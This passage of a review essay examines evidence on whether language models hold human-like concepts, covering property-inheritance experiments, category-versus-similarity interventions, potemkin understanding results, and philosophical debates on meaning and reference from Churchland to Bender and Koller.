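Misra and colleagues interpret the 41% as spurious success, because the models gave the right answer without the knowledge it requires. But guessing would have produced 50%, so the models repeated their mistakes about the real animals more often than chance, as they should if they were inheriting properties. A simple association between *robin* and *fly* would give the same pattern. Adding a distractor rules out that explanation, because both animals then appear in the context. With a distractor in between, getting the fact about the real animals right hardly helped. GPT-J got only about 24% of these pairs right even when it had that fact right, probably because it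 attached the property to whichever new word had been introduced last. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, also scored below chance on a small sample.

These failures are weaker evidence about later models. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, gave the hardest version to 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, along with instructions and up to six worked examples. Most models were near chance without examples, but many did about as well with them as they had on real animals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general principle from cognitive science that passing or failing one test doesn't prove that an ability is present or absent.

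The models could also learn a shortcut from the examples, because the correct word was always the one mentioned first, or always the one mentioned last. The researchers therefore included test items where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. They also rephrased the task as a question, "Which one of them has a flat tail?", so that the answer was one of the two new words and the shortcut was easier to apply. GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B then tended to follow the shortcut. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B stayed above chance overall, as did all four instruction-tuned models, although the tuned OLMo still favoured the word mentioned first.

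### Category membership or similarity

A model might not need categories for inheritance. It could extend a fact about birds to robins just because robins are very similar to typical birds. Similarity influences people too. Sloman found in 1998 that people more readily extended a new fact about birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds.

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, separated the two explanations by including things that resemble a category without belonging to it. For example, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82) on a measure based on people's odd-one-out choices. The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2 with questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins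 are daxable?" They used 4,032 pairs of nouns, half of which consisted of a category and one of its members.

The models answered between 79% and 90% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the similarity measure used to choose the non-members. For both members and non-members, they were more inclined to answer "yes" when the pair was similar. On average, though, they usually favoured "yes" for members and "no" for non-members, whether similarity was high or low. Category membership seems to mostly determine the answer, while similarity affects how confident the model is in it.

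To test what causes these answers, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for a part of the representation that encodes whether one noun is a kind of the other. Their method learns a rotation R of the model's vector at a chosen layer and token, so that some of the rotated coordinates carry this information. The researchers then run the model on a source prompt about birds and robins and a base prompt about birds and orchids, and copy those coordinates from source to base. If P is a matrix that keeps only those coordinates, the new vector is

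h′ = h(base) + RᵀPR(h(source) − h(base))

and the answer about orchids should change from "no" to "yes". The researchers learned the rotation from 3,000 prompts and tested it on others. This table gives the results at the best layer and token, with non-members chosen by the odd-one-out measure.

| | Correct without a swap | Swap works, all pairs | Swap works, category and similarity conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
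| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

As a control, the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with the unrelated words "view" and "chart". The method always did worse with these words, so it wasn't just learning to force any answer the researchers chose.

The conflicting pairs are members with low similarity, such as penguins, and non-members with high similarity, such as bees. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the drop on these pairs that the models' representations mix category with similarity. Part of the drop may come from the models' errors, many of which similarity explains. With a similarity measure based on word senses, the drop was much smaller, and the swap still worked for 81% to 85% of conflicting pairs.

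The experiment is good evidence that these four models use information about category membership to answer such questions. It doesn't show that they use the kind of clusters k-means finds, because the researchers swapped information about how two nouns in a prompt are related, not about where one noun lies among all the others. To test the clusters, they would have to move the model's representation of *robin* from the birds to the fish and see which new facts the model then applied to robins.

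### An invented taxonomy

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, compare clusters and inheritance in the same models. They made up names and properties for eight things, arranged them in a three-level tree, and mixed sentences about them into the training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. No sentence named the categories, which were implied only by shared properties. One of the eight things had an extra property that the text never mentioned for its closest relative.

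After this training, the models rated the extra property as more probable for that relative than properties learned from other categories. Clustering the vectors reproduced the whole tree in OLMo 2 1B and almost all of it in Pythia 160M, whereas before training it reproduced the tree in neither. Eight names can form 315 different balanced trees, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. The preference for the relative disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties.

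With the same amount of data, larger models had a weaker preference. They memorised individual facts faster, which may have made categories less useful. In Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B, a few examples in the prompt could also override the learned tree, so that the models extended new properties according to a different grouping. How much a model relies on a learned category therefore depends on its size and the prompt. But Sobotka and colleagues did not alter the representations, so shared properties could have produced both the clusters and the inheritance without one causing the other.

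### Defining a concept and applying it

Some models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) name this failure after Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a small set of questions, which they call a keystone, is enough to show who understands.

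In the paper's notation, an interpretation f of a concept marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set S of examples is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S must agree with it on every example. If a model can agree with f* on S and still be wrong on other examples, an exam designed for people is not a valid test of the model.

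The researchers used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, write their own, and edit existing ones so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on these tasks for concepts that the model had defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share so that guessing would score 1. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for writing and editing.

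In a separate test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged which it was. The error rates in this table are not doubled, and the last column shows how often a model's judgment contradicted what it had earlier written.

| | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
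| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are incoherent, but only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often gave contradictory answers. Consistency also had little to do with accuracy. Claude wrote the best examples despite its contradictions, while DeepSeek-R1 was almost always consistent but got half of its edits wrong.

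A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline to show how often. It also objects that the examples for psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum about overreacting, labelled by hired experts. Finally, it argues that doubling inflates the error rates, and halves all of them. Halving is correct for classification but not for writing or editing. With 32 written answers per model, an undoubled error rate of 40% has a standard error of about 0.09, which matches the standard error in the paper.

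Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated some of this. They point to failures that no person who understood the concept would make, but they don't measure how well people do. They also tried stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found only modest improvements. But they appear to have counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right for only about 35% of concepts.

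They also ran an automatic test, in which models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. The models' grades were wrong 31% of the time. The researchers call the resulting rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, but an arithmetic error would count against a model even if it understood the concept.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports a similar gap in Claude Sonnet 4, which correctly explained how to compare decimals but stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. None of these rates can be assumed to hold for current models without repeating the tests. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a related method, asking a model to judge whether a list of properties fits a concept, but it doesn't update the rates for the original 32 concepts. Old scores can also be wrong because the tests contain errors. In *How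 Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions. Frontier models were much better at physics than their published scores suggested.

### A structure that predicts performance

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model has to name the word that fits a description, such as *moon* for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama 3 70B gave the exact word for 80% of the THINGS objects when the prompt began with one correct example, and for 89% when it began with 24.

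When the only pair in the prompt matched the description the model was asked about with a meaningless label, the model repeated the label. As the researchers added correct pairs for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead, so it wasn't just copying from the prompt.

Xu and colleagues then compared the distances between the vectors that the model formed from the descriptions. The arrangement of concepts with 24 pairs in the prompt correlated at 0.97 with that for 120 pairs, so it hardly depended on the particular prompt. The arrangement also matched human categories well. Assigning each object to the category whose average vector was most similar to its own was correct 91% of the time, compared with 78% for fastText's static embeddings. The vectors also predicted some of the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the objects.

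The researchers repeated the analysis with 66 other open models, none of them instruction-tuned. Models whose arrangement of concepts was closer to that of Llama 3 70B scored higher on language understanding and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.92).

This correlation doesn't show that the models use the arrangement. The standard of comparison was Llama 3 70B, a strong model, and models with more parameters and training data tended both to resemble it and to do well. If closeness to Llama 3 70B and task scores each had a correlation of 0.85 with the scale of training, holding scale constant would reduce the correlation between them from 0.83 to about 0.39. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

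### Why structure predicts success in some studies

The results differ partly because Xu and colleagues compare models with one another, while the potemkin study tests whether each model can apply the concepts it defines. Suppose one model arranges concepts better than another and classifies 90% of examples correctly, while the other classifies 70% correctly. The arrangement then predicts which model does better, but the better model still misclassifies 10% of the examples, even though it can define the concepts.

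The studies also measure different kinds of structure. Shani and colleagues found no clear correlation between L and MMLU scores, but L measures how compact clusters are, not whether they contain the right things. Closeness to a strong model's arrangement depends on which concepts lie near each other, which is more likely to matter for answering questions.

The source of the vectors also matters. In the reverse dictionary task, researchers take the vector from the point where the model is about to name the concept, so it has to contain what the model needs to choose a word. Taking the vector from there therefore partly guarantees a link with success on the task. A decoder's vector for *robin* in "This is a robin" comes after the bird has been named, so it has to help predict what follows.

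Finally, a model with good clusters may not use them, because some tasks can be solved without categories. In the COMPS experiments, models could rely on word order, and in the experiments by Sobotka and colleagues, large models could memorise the facts.

Researchers could test whether a single model uses its category structure by shifting each concept's vector towards a wrong category and, as a control, shifting it equally far in a random direction. If the shifts towards wrong categories damaged the model's reasoning about those concepts more than the random shifts did, the model would probably be relying on that structure.

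## Arguments from matching structure to understanding

Even if a model relies on its grouping of birds to answer questions, it doesn't follow that the model knows what a bird is. But some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that concepts get their meaning from how they are arranged. Their view suggests an argument from matching clusters to shared meaning:

1. The model's concept clusters match human categories.
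2. If the clusters match, the model's concepts are related to one another as people's concepts are.
3. The meaning of a concept consists in its relations to other concepts.
4. The model's concepts therefore mean what people's concepts mean.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the three premises. The premise that the clusters match is only partly true. In a typical model, the clusters in the best layer agree moderately with psychologists' categories (AMI of about 0.55), but an item's similarity to the category's name barely correlates with how typical the item is of that category.

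Matching clusters are even weaker evidence of matching relations, because a partition records only which items belong together. People also know that robins have wings, lay eggs and are a kind of bird. Cosine similarity can't express even the last of these, because it is the same from *robin* to *bird* as from *bird* to *robin*, whereas all robins are birds but most birds aren't robins. Tests of property inheritance capture more of these relations, but an argument based on them no longer depends on the clusters.

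The argument's central philosophical claim is that meaning consists in relations. Philosophers debated this claim as applied to neural networks long before modern language models.

### Churchland's similarity space

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that a neural network represents meaning as position in a space. The activity of the network's units defines a point, and points close together have similar content. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) discusses his example of a space for faces, whose dimensions are features that affect how alike faces look, such as nose width. Churchland drew three dimensions but thought that people use at least 20. On Churchland's view, two people can understand each other if their concepts are similar, even if they aren't identical.

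Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that Churchland's theory defines closeness only within a single space. Suppose one person knows how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second's lacks, and the theory provides no way to measure how similar their concepts of Nebraska are. Requiring both spaces to have the same dimensions would mean deciding when two dimensions have the same meaning, which is the problem similarity was supposed to avoid.

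Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similar meanings can replace identical ones. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. They also ask what gives the dimensions of the space their meaning. Churchland answered that they get it from their causal connection to the world. But if a dimension for redness gets its meaning from red things, the concept of a dog could get its meaning directly from dogs, and its position in the space would not be needed to explain what it means.

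### Comparing distances across networks

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied that two spaces can be compared without matching their dimensions. Their method, an early form of representational similarity analysis, correlates the distances between points in one network with those in the other.

They tested it on small networks that learned to classify colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Each network received the same samples in one of four forms, which the researchers compare to the way species have different senses. Three forms were based on the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths, and the fourth was the sample's number in a list sorted by colour. The distances in networks trained on the three light-based forms correlated at more than 0.8, and their correlations with the list-number networks were somewhat lower.

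In a second experiment, the networks had between three and ten internal units. Those that received the same form of input correlated at 0.93 on average, despite their different numbers of units. The correlation between networks trained on light and networks trained on list numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mostly to shorter training.

These results show that spaces with different dimensions can be compared. They are weaker evidence that minds with different senses arrange the world alike, because of the 0.3 figure and because the researchers taught every network the same five colour names.

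Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends a similar view of language models. On this view, two spaces represent a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, so comparing them doesn't require interpreting their dimensions. Sparse autoencoders challenge this view because they suggest that the meaning of *king* might instead be a combination of features such as "royal" and "masculine". Grindrod argues that the relational view can still hold under certain conditions.

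Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded by the comparison of distances, because a network's dimensions are units and its positions are patterns of activity, whereas Churchland's theory requires dimensions that stand for properties. Even a perfect way of matching patterns of activity wouldn't show that the matched patterns have the same content.

They give the example of two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One of them also has a dimension for being animate, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts match on the three dimensions they share, but it seems wrong to call the concepts similar. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion of comparing only the part of the space that two minds share. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses distances in the whole space, so the belief about rocks and turtles would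 lower the correlation. But their measure still gives no reason to think that concepts separated by the same distances have the same content.

### Two maps of the same shape

Suppose two cities, Alder and Birch, each have a station, a cathedral and a museum, which in both cities form a triangle with sides of 300, 400 and 500 metres. A map of each city shows the three places as unlabelled dots. The distances are the same on both maps, and a visitor to Birch could find the cathedral with the map of Alder. The distances between the dots therefore don't determine which city a map depicts. The map of Alder is a map of Alder because someone drew it by measuring Alder, or because people use it there.

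In studies of models, researchers supply the labels. They know which vector stands for *robin* because they gave the model that word. They could infer much less from the grouping alone. In the earlier example of 12 words in three categories of four, there are 82,944 ways to assign the words to the points without changing the grouping, and some swap all the birds with all the tools.

A more detailed structure leaves fewer possibilities for what its parts correspond to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite a system that aligned the word embeddings of two languages without a dictionary, well enough to translate between them. That is strong evidence that structure can determine which French word corresponds to which English one. But the alignment only matches one set of embeddings with another, and doesn't connect either set to the things the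 words refer to.

Two networks described earlier show how this can happen. Laakso and Cottrell's list-number networks developed a structure like that of networks trained on light, although they received no measurements of light. The image classifier built by Dujmović and colleagues matched distances in human visual cortex while relying on a single added pixel.

Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such matches are too common to establish what a system represents. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog wouldn't represent asteroids. For a structure to represent something, the system's later processing must respond to the relations within it, and the match must help explain why the system succeeds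 at its task. The map of Alder meets the second condition when used in Alder, because its match with the streets explains why people who follow it reach their destinations.

It is hard to tell whether a language model meets this condition for the world or only for text. The similarities between BERT's vectors for colour words modestly match the similarities between the colours. Williams points out that the model might be using only patterns in how people write about colours. Those patterns reflect the colours, so the match could be a side effect.

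What a model's clusters represent can also depend on the task it was trained to do. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, next-token prediction would still reward a model for answering "Warsaw", because that is what people would write, even though it would be false. Williams argues that later training on human preferences supports a different description of the task, so two models with identical clusters could differ in what they represent.

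### Can a model learn meaning from text?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use the expressions to convey. These intents concern something outside language, such as an open window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it.

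They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of the people. It manages small talk, but when the other person describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can only send vague praise because it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't give her any useful advice.

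Bender and Koller put a similar request to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Present-day chatbots give sensible advice, so the story now looks wrong as a prediction of what such systems would be able to say. But many chatbots also learn from pictures and human ratings, and Bender and Koller's claim covers only models trained on text alone. They allow that a model could learn some meaning from such additional information. They also accept that neural networks capture similarity in meaning, but call this "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". In their view, then, even a perfect match between a model's clusters and human categories would miss most of actual meaning.

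Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, reach a related conclusion from psychology. They consider language models fairly successful at predicting which words people find similar, but list five other things that people do with word meanings:

- describe what they see, and understand such descriptions
- choose words to suit their goals
- respond appropriately to instructions
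- understand new combinations, such as "apartment dog"
- change their beliefs because of what others tell them

Lake and Murphy tested an image-captioning system whose training data included about 2,750 scenes with umbrellas. It described ordinary umbrellas well, but mostly failed on pictures of animals sheltering under leaves and flowers. A separate object-recognition system typically ranked "umbrella" 181st out of 1,000 labels for those pictures. They conclude that the systems had learned what umbrellas look like without learning what they are for.

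Current models are much better at describing pictures and following instructions than the systems from 2020, so the case for understanding is stronger now by Lake and Murphy's standard. But it is stronger because of what models can do, and a clustering score doesn't measure any of the five abilities.

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that meaning depends on reference, the connection between words and things. People understand "justice", which has no obvious object, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. Even "postage stamp" doesn't depend on any particular set of objects. Stamps could be made of glass, exist only online or, for intelligent ants, consist of scent. Something is a stamp because of its role, which is that people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

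In conceptual role theory, reference is an optional part of a word's meaning. People's concepts shape what they write, so text can reveal the rest of the meaning, much as the moon's path can reveal the gravity that shapes it. On this view, whether a model has learned a concept depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so studying those states is the right way to find out.

The stamp example is a convincing argument that a concept is more than a set of objects. But it doesn't show that relations alone are enough, because people who imagine scented stamps have already seen letters and handled money. The relations that Piantadosi and Hill describe are also much richer than similarity. A cluster containing *stamp*, *letter* and *envelope* doesn't encode which of them people pay for or which goes on the outside. Their theory therefore supports the claim that meaning consists in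 relations, but not the claim that matching clusters are enough to establish the right relations.

Another reply is that models inherit reference from people. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of the Andromeda galaxy. People who have never seen it can talk about it because they belong to a community that uses its name, and models trained on that community's texts may refer to it in the same way. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a version of this argument that covers proper names and some general terms. If the argument is right, reference depends little on how a model clusters concepts. A model that grouped *Andromeda* with brands of shoes could still refer to the galaxy, just as a person confused about what Andromeda is can.

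In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Kinds and degrees of understanding

Some of this disagreement comes from treating understanding as all or nothing. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds, each of which builds on the one before:

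| Kind of understanding | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | one internal feature that connects different descriptions of the same thing | recognising the Golden Gate Bridge from its name, a description or a photograph |
| State of the world | connections between features that represent facts | linking Michael Jordan to basketball |
| Principled | a compact procedure in place of many memorised facts | working out sums by a general rule |

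The arithmetic example was added here as an illustration, and the other examples come from Beckmann and Queloz. A match between clusters and categories is relevant mainly to the first kind of understanding they describe. For that kind, they require a feature that responds reliably to its subject, responds most strongly to that subject alone, and affects what the model does. A match is incomplete evidence even here, because a cluster of bird names could exist without any feature that meets these conditions. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that met them for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

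Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model can combine sophisticated mechanisms with crude shortcuts. That would help explain how a model can define a concept correctly and then misapply it. It means that evidence of understanding on one task may not carry over to another.

Piantadosi and Hill similarly argue that having a concept is a matter of degree. People had a concept of water before they knew that it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched that concept without creating it. By the same reasoning, models' poor match with people on ratings of bodily movement may show that the models' concepts lack some detail, rather than that they have no meaning.

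### Why a poor match doesn't show a lack of understanding

A low match with human categories can reflect a different way of dividing things up rather than a lack of understanding. A botanist who groups tomatoes and cucumbers with the fruits would match an ordinary shopper's categories poorly, despite knowing more about both. Spanish speakers use one everyday word, *dedo*, for fingers and toes, but they still understand what a toe is.

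Whether a grouping makes sense also depends on its purpose. Piantadosi and Hill recount an example in which the odd-looking category "prime numbers or apples" contains the things to discuss with Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. A model could likewise have a sensible grouping that is more useful for predicting text than for sorting objects.

*Avoiding Conflict* explains that differences in expertise can affect what speakers know about the words they share. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) mention evidence that philosophers apply the word "knowledge" differently from other people. People also differ in how they apply more ordinary words, for example when deciding whether something is a cup or a bowl.

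To measure such differences, Marti and colleagues asked about 900 people in the United States to compare animals. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and answered every question twice. People repeated their own answers 88% of the time. The researchers then grouped people with similar response patterns, using a statistical model that allows for inconsistent answers, and found between 5 and 13 variants of each animal concept. Depending on the animal, two randomly chosen people had roughly a 14% to 70% chance of sharing a variant.

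In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged which features applied to animals or politicians, and their answers showed between 6 and 11 variants for the animals. Most people agreed that seals are slippery but split over whether seals are graceful. People were largely unaware of such differences. In the first experiment, they usually expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, whatever the true figure.

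These differences don't necessarily affect categories, since two people can disagree about whether finches are more like whales or penguins and still agree that a finch is a bird. The number of variants may also be too high. People answered each question twice in the same session, so some may have remembered their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The model could then count random variation as a difference in concepts.

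Marti and colleagues also report an average agreement between people of 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%, but these can't be simple rates of agreement. If a share p of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is never less than 0.5. The 33% must come from some other calculation, so the 50% average shouldn't be used as a ceiling for models.

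A ceiling for cluster scores would have to come from comparing individual people's groupings. Suppose two people sort four fruits, four vegetables and four tools, and disagree only about the tomato, which one puts with the fruits and the other with the vegetables. The ARI between their groupings is 0.74. A model that scored 0.74 against either person would therefore match that person as well as the other one does. The category lists that Shani and colleagues used don't show how individuals would sort the items, so it isn't clear how far an AMI of 0.55 falls short of what one person would score against another.

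A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If 80% of people choose the same answer to each question, two random people agree 68% of the time, but a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 80% of the time. Beating the average agreement between people therefore wouldn't show that the model understands the concepts better than they do. A fairer test would score both people and models against the majority, as Linhardt and colleagues did.
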